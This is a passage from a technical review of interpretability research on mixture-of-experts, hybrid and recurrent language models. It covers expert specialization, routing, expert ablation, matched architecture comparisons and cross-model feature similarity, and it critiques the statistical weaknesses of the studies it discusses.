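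Token types also explain part of routing. Lasy and colleagues tested how well the current token alone predicts which experts will run, using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with both misses and false alarms. Predictions from the token alone scored 0.56 in a late layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open MoE model, and 0.30 in a middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B. Predictions from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which also reflect the surrounding text, scored 0.74 for OLMoE and 0.73 for GPT-OSS. The surrounding text therefore helps predict routing, which it would not do if each expert only processed one type of token, such as commas or numbers.

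### Are the neurons inside an expert easier to interpret?

Herbst and colleagues first studied individual neurons rather than whole experts. They compared six MoE models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX superscripts, function calls in code and capital letters. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of that concept.

Within each expert or dense feed-forward layer, they chose the k neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples. They trained a probe on those k neurons and tested it on tokens they had held back. The F1 score is

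F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct and R is the share of true examples that it finds.

Suppose the concept is "verb", the probe uses one neuron (k = 1), and the test set contains 100 verbs and 100 other tokens. A neuron specialized for verbs might fire on 95 of the verbs and 5 of the other tokens, which gives a precision and recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.95. A polysemantic neuron that responds to both verbs and numbers might fire on 90 verbs and 60 numbers, which gives a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.72. With k = 2, the probe could add a neuron that fires only on numbers and use it to cancel these false positives. A large improvement in F1 from k = 1 to higher values of k therefore suggests that the concept is spread over several neurons.

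The MoE models did better in all four concept categories, and their lead was largest with a single neuron (k = 1), which often did nearly as well as many. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. The advantage was also larger in models with sparser routing. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts, scored noticeably better than Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8.

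Each score comes from the best neuron the procedure could find. The results therefore show that the MoE models have a clean neuron for most of the concepts tested, but not that most neurons in an expert are clean.

### Two possible biases

Each expert's probe uses only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, while a dense model's probe uses all 5,000. Herbst and colleagues chose this deliberately and acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. But this filtering can also unbalance the examples and non-examples. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are verbs, a probe that always predicts "verb" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.95 without using any neuron. On a balanced set, the same probe would score only 0.67. Unless the researchers rebalanced the data, an expert could seem to have an excellent verb neuron largely because the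 router had sent it mostly verbs.

Filtering could also make the test harder for experts. If an expert receives only mathematical text, its probe has to distinguish superscripts from similar mathematical symbols, while a dense model's probe is also given many tokens from ordinary prose, which are easy to rule out.

The other possible bias comes from choosing the best result from more candidates in the MoE model. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the best layer of a dense model, but the best expert in any layer of an MoE model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 × 128 = 6,144 experts, while the dense Qwen3-4B has 36 layers. At k = 1, the procedure therefore chooses among 6,144 neurons in the MoE model and 36 in the dense model.

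Experts also have less test data. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives 5,000 × 8/128 ≈ 312 of the tokens, and a quarter of these, about 78, are for testing. If every probe in both models had a true accuracy of 80%, the best of 6,144 probes would score about 95% on 78 tokens by luck, while the best of 36 would score about 82% on 1,250 tokens. These figures assume the worst case, in which the researchers used the same tokens to choose the best probe and to score it.

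Chance could also produce the trend with sparser routing. Mixtral has only 256 experts, and each receives four times the share of tokens that an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B does, so chance would raise Mixtral's best score less.

MoE models may still have an advantage, but its size is uncertain. For a fairer test, researchers could divide each dense layer into as many groups of neurons as the MoE layer has experts, and give each group a similarly filtered set of tokens. They could then choose the best group or expert on one set of tokens and score it on another.

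### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues next studied whole experts. For each expert in 14 layers of three MoE models, they found the passages where it changed the residual stream most. They measured the change as the length of the expert's output vector multiplied by its routing weight.

A language model read 20 of these passages, along with the tokens that the expert promoted, and wrote a short label for the expert. A second language model then used the label to tell 10 of the expert's passages from 10 passages for other experts. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored above 0.9.

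The experts' labels mostly describe narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert completes chemical names such as "glutamine", another closes LaTeX brackets, and a third supplies terms from role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad subjects or simple token processing.

Some labels were too narrow. One expert's label described it as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.". It also helped complete "jungle", "Answers" and web addresses, so the label scored only 0.46.

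To test the labels on new text, Herbst and colleagues picked 30 OLMoE experts and generated 20 sentences for each from its label. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should be active at "the" and raise the logit of "room". In most cases, the expert was one of the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. Almost any expert that ran would meet this criterion, because OLMoE runs only eight experts in each layer per token.

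The router consistently chose the expert on sentences that matched its label, which is better evidence because a random expert would run on only one token in eight. On sentences for other experts, the expert stayed inactive about 80% of the time, close to the 87.5% expected by chance. The labels therefore help predict when an expert will run. But the test measured each expert's direct contribution without switching any expert off, so it can't show that the model needed any of them.

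Herbst and colleagues also tried to test their conclusion without labels. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and scored how much each expert's tokens differed from the average for its layer, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). For the tokens that the LaTeX expert promotes, the score rose from 0.05 with 10 clusters to 0.35 with 5,000. They take such a rise as evidence that late experts perform precise tasks rather than cover broad subjects.

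But smaller clusters tend to raise this score for any expert, because merging clusters can hide differences but not create them, so a biology specialist's score would probably rise too. Comparing the tokens an expert receives with those it promotes is more informative. The LaTeX expert scored only 0.07 for the tokens it received, even with 5,000 clusters. Varied input and narrow output suggest that an expert performs a task rather than handling one type of token.

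### Bundles of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues used SAE features to study what makes the router choose an expert. For each expert i, they defined the margin

mᵢ = hᵢ − τᵢ

where hᵢ is the router's score for the expert. If the model runs k experts per token, τᵢ is the k-th highest score among the other experts, so expert i runs when mᵢ is positive. They estimated how much the margin would fall if each feature were absent, and favoured features that mattered mainly when the expert actually ran.

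They then took the 20 best features for each expert and had a language model describe them. After sorting the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning, they counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. The average was 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in a late layer of GPT-OSS-20B. A single subject would give 1, and random assignment would give about

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

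An expert's features are more closely related than a random set of features, but they usually cover many topics. One expert, for example, responded to both medical conditions and electronic components.

Neither reference point is exact. An expert that specializes in medicine might use features for anatomy, drugs and hospital procedures. These could fall into several clusters, so it wouldn't necessarily score 1. The figure of 16.6 assumes all the clusters are the same size. If some are much larger, random features would fall into fewer clusters, and the real experts would be closer to random than they seem. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert. If two experts deal with the same subject, each may lose related features to the other and look more mixed than it is.

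In another experiment, which didn't use the clusters, they predicted routing in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B. The F1 score was 0.28 when they used only the strongest feature on each token and 0.79 when they used 128 features. The router therefore depends on many features, although this doesn't show that those features are unrelated.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might put unrelated features in the same expert, the first of which is that it reduces interference. Two features can share neurons with few errors if they rarely occur together. Recipes hardly ever contain C code, so an expert that handles both will seldom have to do so at once. Anatomy and disease often appear in the same passage, so sharing neurons between them would cause more errors.

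The second reason is that training penalizes unequal use of experts. Suppose a batch of training text is entirely about law, and the model runs 8 of 64 experts per token. Under equal use, each expert processes 12.5% of the legal tokens, so the penalty discourages having a few legal specialists.

This argument depends on batches being small. OLMoE's batches contain about 4 million tokens, enough to cover a wide range of subjects, so the effect should be weak in OLMoE unless its developers applied the penalty to smaller groups of tokens. Training the same model with different batch sizes, and without the penalty, would test the explanation.

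Lasy and colleagues also tested the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues on a harder task. The test included any passage in which an expert ran, not only those where it had its largest effects. Only 15% of the passages were positive, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 score of 0.26. The table gives average F1 scores over several layers.

| Description based on | OLMoE-1B-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
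|---|---|---|
| The expert's most frequent tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Passages where the expert has most effect (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| SAE features that predict routing | 0.60 | 0.49 |

These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 0.8, because the passages and scoring rules were different. But they suggest that the short labels describe an expert's strongest effects much better than its full range of uses. In OLMoE, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. The new descriptions are much longer and draw on 45 features per expert, so they can cover several unrelated uses, but they still leave a lot of routing unexplained.

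### Can neurons be clean and experts mixed?

The two studies mostly measure different things. Herbst and colleagues probe neurons on tokens that have already reached an expert, while Lasy and colleagues study why the router sent them there. If an expert had one neuron that responded only to LaTeX brackets and another only to spices, a one-neuron probe would work for each concept, even though the expert as a whole handles unrelated material.

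The studies conflict on whether a whole expert has one function. Herbst and colleagues argue that clean neurons and selective routing make each expert a coherent unit, but features that fall into 11 clusters don't look like one task. An expert might have one dominant effect and many smaller ones. A short label would then match the passages where the expert's effect is strongest and fail on the rest, which is roughly what Lasy and colleagues found.

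The interference argument also fits poorly with clean neurons, because if unrelated features go to the same expert to share neurons, those neurons should respond to unrelated concepts. The probes can't rule out such neurons, since they covered only 58 concepts and were used to find the best neuron for each. An expert could have a clean neuron for verbs and hundreds of polysemantic neurons for everything else.

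Toy models give some support to the idea that experts reduce superposition. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. The dense network used all 20 dimensions, while the MoE versions divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and MoE networks with more experts packed fewer. Features in different experts can't interfere because they don't use the same dimensions.

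In this comparison, the share of experts that ran was always between 20% and 25%, so the trend came from dividing the network into more, smaller experts. Superposition also fell in other toy models, where Chaudhari and colleagues made routing sparser by running one expert at a time and increasing the total number of experts.

The MoE models had less superposition, but the dense network reconstructed the features more accurately in every condition. The gap narrowed as the number of experts rose. In 100 toy MoE models with ordinary starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts represented none of their features cleanly.

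Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" differently, to describe a feature whose direction doesn't overlap with those of other features. Such a direction may still involve several neurons, so their result doesn't directly predict whether one-neuron probes will succeed. Because their artificial features were independent, with none more closely related to some features than to others, the models can't show whether an expert collects related or unrelated features.

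If individual experts serve several functions, combinations of experts may be easier to interpret. GPT-OSS-20B has only 32 experts per layer, but it runs four for each token, which allows 35,960 combinations per layer. Lasy and colleagues suggest studying these combinations or the path a token takes through experts in successive layers. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) proposes the path as the unit of analysis. There are far more paths than experts, so researchers would need some way to group them.

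### Removing experts

In most layers, removing one expert does little visible damage. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the highest-weighted experts from one OLMoE layer at a time. In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083, which lowers the probability of the right token by at most about 8%. In layer 15, the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, which lowers the probability by about 35%.

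Later layers may make up for the loss of the experts, so these small effects don't mean that the experts have no particular function. But if removing seven experts hardly matters, removing one is unlikely to reveal what it does.

*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tested whether removing an expert that the researchers had linked to a concept, such as religion or clock times, does more harm than removing a similar expert with no link to it. The model's own routing had selected each linked expert. Across 64 prompts per concept, removing the linked expert did not reliably cause more harm. For clock times, the model's confidence in its answer was 99.98% before the removal, which could have hidden some damage. Other experts may also have compensated for the missing one.

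A few experts matter for almost everything. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three experts from the early layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text to 59.86, while removing three from the last layer instead gave a perplexity of only 8.71. The early experts can't be specialists in a narrow subject if losing them makes the model so much worse at predicting ordinary text. They may do general work, like the early feed-forward layers in Qwen2.5-7B that write extreme values into the residual stream.

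Switching off the right set of experts can stop a model from recalling a particular fact. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) used questions that a model answered correctly in some languages but not in others to identify the experts it needed for each answer. When the researchers switched off each question's experts in GLM-4.5-Air, the model could no longer answer 69 of 381 questions (18%) in any language, but it could still answer the rest in at least one. Switching off experts linked to a different question did only slightly more harm than switching off random ones, so the chosen experts mattered for specific questions and weren't just important in general.

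This fits the earlier finding that one expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B contributed to some facts without fully determining the answer. It also gives some reason to remove experts in sets rather than one at a time. But removing or patching an expert, like editing one, can change which experts later routers select.

### Experts designed to be easy to interpret

Instead of interpreting large experts after training, developers can make them much smaller. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained models with 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. Each expert computes

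E(h) = u · SiLU(d · h)

where h is the token's vector, d is the one direction the expert responds to, u is the one direction it writes, and SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. To see what an expert promotes, a researcher can multiply u by the model's final matrix and read off the tokens with the highest scores. One expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". Another, in layer 5, promotes "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome".

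The router is also easier to inspect. It gives each expert a position in a 64-dimensional space and chooses the experts closest to the token. The choice depends on context too. Of the experts used for "bank" in either "muddy river bank" or "the central bank", only about 14% were used in both. A version with an ordinary router predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 32.8 instead of 33.9.

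Ternovtsii and Bilak's results don't support their claim that their experts are monosemantic by construction. When they inspected the top ten tokens for each of the 8,192 experts, only about 15% of the experts had a single clear theme. Another 8% seemed to turn one concept into another, 12% dealt with very common tokens or tokenizer artefacts, and the remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic. An expert with one output direction can still have several meanings, because that direction can promote several unrelated groups of words.

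An expert of this kind is essentially one neuron with its own router position, so the design makes experts easier to interpret partly by shrinking them to the size of a neuron. It doesn't show that larger experts, with hundreds or thousands of neurons, each have one function.

The clear specialists affect the output. Blocking one time expert reduced the probability of time words by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking one geographical expert reduced the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control, because an expert picked at random from 1,024 is unlikely to be in use. Blocking experts for number words and for connectives such as "moreover" made almost no difference, because the model rarely chose them on the test prompts.

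Replacing the geographical expert's output direction is a better test because the researchers also tried it on unrelated prompts. The replacement reduced the probability of geographical words by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on the unrelated ones.

These models have fewer than 100 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia text. Lasy and colleagues note that routing also becomes easier to interpret in other designs with very many experts, but that some of these need more experts than can be trained efficiently. Using smaller experts also means there are more of them to interpret. Even one of these small models has 8,192 experts, while Mixtral has 256.

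## Is it the architecture or the training? Evidence from matched models

Most of the evidence so far, including the comparison of Pythia with Qwen2.5, is limited because the models differ in training data and recipe as well as in architecture. A few studies hold nearly everything except the architecture fixed, but some differences can't be removed. Two architectures whose weights have different shapes can't start from the same weights. And if one architecture learns faster, researchers can match the models on amount of training or on final loss, but not on both.

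| Comparison | Held equal | Still different | Evidence about location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B converted into a hybrid | the original model, its feed-forward layers and the weights of the attention heads it keeps | the researchers chose which heads to keep by their role in retrieval | direct, but partly built in |
| Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B | tokenizer, most of the data and recipe | head sizes, later training stages, random seed | none |
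| Small models on synthetic tasks | data, data order, training steps, approximate size | only the design, as far as possible | indirect |
| Transformers with wide and normal feed-forward layers | data and final loss | size and number of training steps | rough, by type of layer |
| Mamba and Pythia | training text and tokenizer | other training settings, random seed | by depth only |

### How much the random seed changes

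A random seed determines a model's initial weights and often the order of its training text. Two models that differ only in their seeds show how much where functions are located can vary within one architecture. A difference between two architectures has to be larger than that variation before anyone can attribute it to the architecture.

Changing only the random seed can sometimes move a function to another layer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers trained to match nested brackets. These models normally relied on specialized attention in layer 1, but a model trained with one extra seed had its specialized attention in layer 0 and reached comparable accuracy on distant brackets. If the two runs had used different architectures, this difference would have looked like an effect of the architecture.

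Language models may be more consistent, at least in outline. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four training runs of one small model and found very similar large-scale structure, along with smaller differences that it did not explain. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) studied heads that attend to the previous token in several seeds of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared earlier in training and became stronger in the larger models, although all the models had the same training data. Comparisons between architectures therefore need to match model size as well as training data.

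*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) treated the question of whether specialized heads appear in the same places across seeds as still open. It set out to check this in nine versions of Pythia-14M, each saved at 154 points during training. The checkpoints needed for a proper baseline therefore exist, but only for very small models.

Measurements can also be noisy within a single trained model. To check that a circuit matters, researchers often remove the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), eight random draws in Pythia-1B gave results from 0.65% to 28.3%, against a baseline of 4.05%. The paper's original draw gave 36.05%. In OLMo-1B, a similar-sized model from another developer, the draws hardly differed. A single random draw could therefore be an adequate control for one model and badly misleading for another.

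### Converting a transformer into a hybrid

Converting an existing model avoids the need to train two models from scratch. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* did this with Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads:

1. The researchers removed each head in turn and measured how well the model could still look up values in a list of key-value pairs.
2. They kept the 20 heads whose removal did the most damage, with all their weights.
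3. They replaced the other 492 with recurrent heads similar to those in Mamba-2, and kept the feed-forward layers.
4. They trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original, using 12 billion tokens.

They then removed the hybrid's heads one at a time and called a head critical if accuracy fell below 70% without it. Eleven of the 20 attention heads (55%) were critical, compared with 5 of the 492 recurrent heads (1%). They conclude that retrieval remains localized in attention.

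The word "remains" is accurate because the 20 heads already did retrieval, which is why the researchers chose them. They kept what they had learned when they became part of the hybrid. The other 492 positions had already mattered less for retrieval. If the researchers had filled those positions with new attention heads instead of recurrent ones, retrieval might have been split between the two groups in much the same way. Bick and colleagues' layer swap has a similar limitation, since the layers they put back had also learned their functions in the original Llama.

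However, some of the function did move to a recurrent head in layer 9. Removing that head cut accuracy to 1.6%, about as low as removing the most important attention heads did. The head was new, so it must have learned its role during the conversion. It might look up values itself, or it might help build the query for an attention head, as the Address block does in Qwen3.5, and ablation can't distinguish between the two.

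Accuracy on the lookup task also fell as the recurrent state shrank. With the same 20 attention heads, it was 99.3% with a state size of 64, 90.0% with 8 and 72.6% with 4. The attention heads evidently depended in part on the recurrent heads.

The same paper contains better evidence that retrieval can move. To show that choosing individual heads saves memory, the researchers also tested hybrids that kept whole attention layers at fixed positions. Those layers contained few of the heads that had mattered most in the original model.

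| Attention kept | Heads kept | How many were in the original's top 20 | Key-value lookup | Extracting facts from web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 13.2% | 27.7% |
| The ten best heads | 10 | 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% |
| Layers 1 and 13 | 64 | 1 | 92.0% | 55.0% |
| Layers 1, 6 and 11 | 96 | 3 | 97.6% | 50.9% |
| Layers 2, 6, 10 and 14 | 128 | 4 | 99.1% | 75.6% |

The hybrid with attention only in layers 1 and 13 kept just one of the top 20 heads, but it still answered 92% of the lookup questions. Heads that had contributed little to retrieval before the conversion probably took it over because they were the attention heads that remained. This fits the argument that a function ends up wherever the model can learn it most easily. The weaker results on web pages suggest that retrieval moved only partly to these heads, or that one or two layers of attention aren't enough for harder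 retrieval.

This is still an inference from accuracy, because the researchers didn't report removing heads from these hybrids. The conversion methods also differed, since they replaced attention gradually in the hybrid with layers 1 and 13. A direct test would be to keep 20 heads that the original model did not use for retrieval, convert the rest, and remove heads from the resulting hybrid. If the kept heads had become critical for retrieval, it would have moved there because they are attention heads, not because of what they had already learned.

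### Two models from almost the same recipe

The closest thing to a controlled experiment at full scale is a pair of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 7B uses sliding-window attention in three out of four layers and full attention in the rest. Olmo Hybrid 7B keeps the full-attention layers but replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent. The comparison is therefore between recurrence and local attention, not attention in general.

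The match isn't perfect. According to *Olmo Hybrid*, the new model has 30 heads per layer instead of 32, with different dimensions, and 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion. The developers also doubled the batch size in a later stage of training, filtered the data for that stage slightly differently, and removed the rotary position encoding from the released version. These differences are much smaller than those between Pythia and Qwen2.5.

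Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, gave both released models the same text and compared the probabilities they assigned to each actual next token:

Δ = log p_hybrid − log p_transformer

A positive Δ means that the hybrid made the better prediction. Δ averaged 0.0384 for content words, such as nouns and verbs, which means the hybrid gave the right word a probability about 3.9% higher than the transformer did. For function words, such as "the" and "of", Δ averaged 0.0238, or a probability about 2.4% higher. The difference between content and function words remained when Li and Merrill controlled for word frequency, difficulty and several other factors.

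The hybrid's advantage nearly disappeared on repeated phrases, and the longer the repeated sequence of tokens, the closer Δ came to zero. The hybrid also gained less on closing brackets than on opening ones in prose, code and markup. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at recalling which person had which role or attribute, while the transformer was better at closing a bracket or tag opened 32 to 1,024 tokens earlier.

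Li and Merrill hypothesize that recurrent layers help a model keep track of the situation a text describes, while attention helps it copy and match earlier text. They say they did not trace the advantage to particular layers or heads.

Loss can't show where a function is located, because it depends on the output of the whole model. Neither model has an advantage on repeated phrases, perhaps because both copy them using the full-attention layers they have in common. But Δ would also be zero if the hybrid copied them equally well with its recurrent layers. The Δ of 0.0384 on content words could also have two explanations. The recurrent layers might track people and objects themselves, or they might take over routine local work so that the attention layers can do the tracking.

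Li and Merrill also compared three models with 1 billion parameters. This comparison comes closer to answering the question because one of the models has no attention. The developers trained a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model on matched data with the same budget. Averaged over all tokens, the recurrent model and the transformer had similar losses. But on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of the other two, so it gave the right token a probability 10% to 18% lower. On content words that didn't complete a repeated sequence, the recurrent model had a lower loss than the transformer, and the hybrid had the lowest.

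The hybrid differs from the recurrent model mainly in having attention layers, so those layers must be responsible for most of its advantage in copying, directly or indirectly. To find out whether the effect is direct, researchers would have to intervene inside the models, for example by moving recurrent states or attention outputs between prompts, as Zeng and colleagues did. The two 7B models would be unusually good subjects because, if the same test found a function in different places in each, that difference would be much easier to attribute to the architecture than one between Llama and Qwen.

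Olmo Hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same MMLU score during pretraining. Some of its advantage on content words after equal training could therefore be what any model gains from more training. Comparing the two models at points where their average losses were equal would help separate this gain from the effect of the architecture.

The other complication is the random seed, since there is only one full training run of each design. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that when models of the same architecture are trained with different seeds, their predictions agree less reliably on content words than on function words. The Olmo models also differ most on content words. Disagreement between seeds needn't favour either run, so it doesn't explain why the hybrid is better on average,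 but it does make the exact size of the advantage uncertain.

### Small models trained under identical conditions

Small models take little enough compute that researchers can train them many times with tighter controls. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave transformers and recurrent models of similar size the same synthetic data in the same order, for the same number of training steps. The tasks tested separate skills, such as storing facts or following a chain of lookups. Allen-Zhu used synthetic tasks because ordinary benchmarks are too noisy at this scale. When models with 1.3 billion parameters are trained on 100 billion tokens of real text, random variation between training runs can change benchmark accuracy by 2% to 4%, as much as many reported differences between architectures.

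The main subject of the study is a small component called a Canon layer, which mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Here ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and the w's are learned weights. This is essentially the short convolution that combines neighbouring tokens in Mamba, but designers can add it to any architecture and at several points in each layer.

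When Allen-Zhu removed the built-in convolution from Mamba-2, its performance fell to that of gated linear attention, a simpler recurrent design. Adding Canon layers to gated linear attention made it better than Mamba-2. Most of the apparent difference between the two therefore came from a minor component that only Mamba-2 had. The same could be true of many comparisons between "Mamba" and "the transformer", because each name covers several components. A matched pair can show that the architecture matters without showing which component is responsible.

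In one of Allen-Zhu's simpler experiments, a one-layer transformer needed vectors with at least 128 entries to copy a sequence of 500 tokens. With a second layer, or with one layer plus Canon layers, 16 entries were enough. This makes sense if the Canon layers do the previous-token step of induction, which an extra attention layer would otherwise have to do. If so, adding one small component moves a step of the algorithm out of attention, even though the data and training are the same. Allen-Zhu measured only accuracy, so confirming that the step moved would require patching.

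Allen-Zhu says that accuracy after a fixed amount of training shows how quickly each design acquires a skill, not what it could eventually learn. With Canon layers in every model, recurrent designs stored about 40% more knowledge than transformers, but transformers could follow chains of lookups two to four times as long. The recurrent states had plenty of room for the task, so Allen-Zhu attributes the recurrent models' shorter chains to errors that build up as they compress and retrieve information.

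Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined the role of feed-forward layers more directly in *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* They trained BERT-style and GPT-style models on the same data, making the feed-forward layers in some of them eight times as wide as usual. They then compared models with similar loss rather than equal training, reasoning that any remaining difference was more likely to come from the design.

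The researchers measured each layer's contribution by testing how accurately they could predict the output token from the vectors before and after that layer. Suppose accuracy is 20% before an attention layer, 25% after it and 35% after the feed-forward layer that follows. The attention layer contributed 5 percentage points and the feed-forward layer 10, so the feed-forward layer's share of the total is two thirds. Feed-forward layers had a larger share in the models where they were wide. When the researchers moved some of the extra width into the attention part, the feed-forward layer's share fell as the layer shrank.

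This is one of the few results in which researchers changed the architecture, kept the data and the loss about the same, and saw the work shift from one type of component to another. The result is coarse, because it concerns types of layer rather than particular functions. It also shows where the answer becomes readable, not which parts the model needs. The shift itself is unsurprising, since one would expect a much larger component to do more.

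### Do Mamba and Pythia learn the same features?

The Mamba and Pythia models that researchers usually compare share a tokenizer and a training set, the Pile, which is a large public collection of text. Wang and colleagues took advantage of this in *Towards Universality*. Besides comparing Pythia with Mamba and with a second Pythia seed, as described earlier, they trained a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia and compared it with the first.

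| What they compared the Pythia features with | What differs | Average correlation of the best matches |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, new SAEs | the SAEs | 0.81 |
| Pythia with another seed | the SAEs and the model's seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | the SAEs, the seed and the architecture | 0.74 |

The average falls short of 1 mostly because the SAEs don't find exactly the same features twice, even in the same model. Changing the seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture by only 0.02 more. No other comparison of architectures covered so far has such a clear baseline.

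The 0.02 may be too small, however. Wang and colleagues trained one SAE per layer, and Mamba has 24 layers while Pythia has 12. Each Pythia feature therefore had about 590,000 possible partners in Mamba but about 295,000 in the other Pythia model. With twice as many candidates, the best match would tend to be better even if the models were no more alike. Using only every second Mamba layer would make the comparison fairer.

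The study also found that a feature in one of Pythia's layers usually had its best match about the same fraction of the way through Mamba. For example, a feature in layer 6 of 12 tended to match one near layer 12 of 24. Because both models were trained on the same text, this supports the idea that the two designs build up their features in a similar order and at a similar pace. But the SAEs read the residual stream, which carries a feature onward after some component has written it, so they show roughly where a feature is present but not which component produced it.

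A more recent study reports much stronger agreement. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a Pythia feature. The match between these models is looser than in the earlier study, since this Pythia is about half the size of Mamba and its developers trained it on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents. The bigger problem is the similarity score:

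J = tokens on which both features are active ÷ tokens on which at least one is active

A score of 1 means the two features are active on exactly the same tokens. The best matches for all 12,288 Mamba features scored between 0.234 and 0.411, and Nagaraj and colleagues counted anything above 0.35 as strong alignment. Even the closest match was rather loose, since two features that are active equally often and score 0.411 share only 58% of their active tokens. By contrast, more than 30% of the Pythia features in *Towards Universality* had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, although correlation is a different measure.

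The narrow range of scores is suspicious. Some features, such as those that respond to a single punctuation mark, should be easy to match, but none scored close to 1. One possible reason is that Nagaraj and colleagues counted a feature as active whenever its value was even slightly above zero. Suppose a Mamba feature is weakly active on 40% of all tokens, and some Pythia feature is active on every token. Their score is 0.40, regardless of what either feature represents. If many features behave like this, nearly all of them will appear to align.

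Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds from the scores themselves and had no baseline from random pairs of features. Without that baseline, the figure of 99.98% is very weak evidence that the two models learned the same concepts. They also suggest that Mamba's limited state makes it combine unrelated bits of formatting in one feature, such as slashes in web addresses and hyphens in school grades. They base this on a single pair of features. Their dictionary for Mamba was much smaller than the one for Pythia (12,288 features against 32,768), which could cause the same mixing.

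Usama and Chang give another reason to be careful with similarity scores. They compared 14 trained language models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models treat the same prompts as similar to one another. If X and Y hold the two models' vectors for the same prompts, with one row per prompt and the average subtracted, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Trained models averaged 0.612. Versions with random weights, which had learned nothing, averaged 0.864. A second measure, which checks whether two models have the same nearest neighbours for each prompt, also gave the untrained models a higher score, 0.592 against 0.435.

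Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the design that transformers share, and that training makes models less alike. The similarity may also have a simpler cause. Heads with random weights tend to spread their attention widely, so their output is close to an average over the prompt, and averages over the same prompt will be related in any model. Either way, a high score doesn't show that two models learned the same thing. Among trained models, the score fell from 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly to 0.274 in the layers after that.

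All 14 models are transformers, so the study doesn't show how similar an untrained Mamba and an untrained Pythia would be. *Towards Universality* doesn't make that comparison either, since its baselines all use trained models. The comparison could matter there because the closest matches were mostly features that respond to a single token. A model with random weights still gives every token its own vector, so an SAE might recover such features even from an untrained model. Training the same SAEs on untrained copies of both models would show how much of the 0.74 comes from what the models learned.

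## Which interpretability methods carry over to new architectures

Researchers can compare where a function is located in two architectures only if they can run the same test on both. That depends mostly on which parts of the model the test reads or changes. Mamba, hybrid and mixture-of-experts (MoE) models all have a residual stream, so methods that use only the residual stream need little adaptation. Methods defined on attention patterns or heads need new definitions where attention works differently or is missing. Recurrent states and routers have no counterpart in GPT-2, so studying them requires new tools.

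### Methods that use the residual stream

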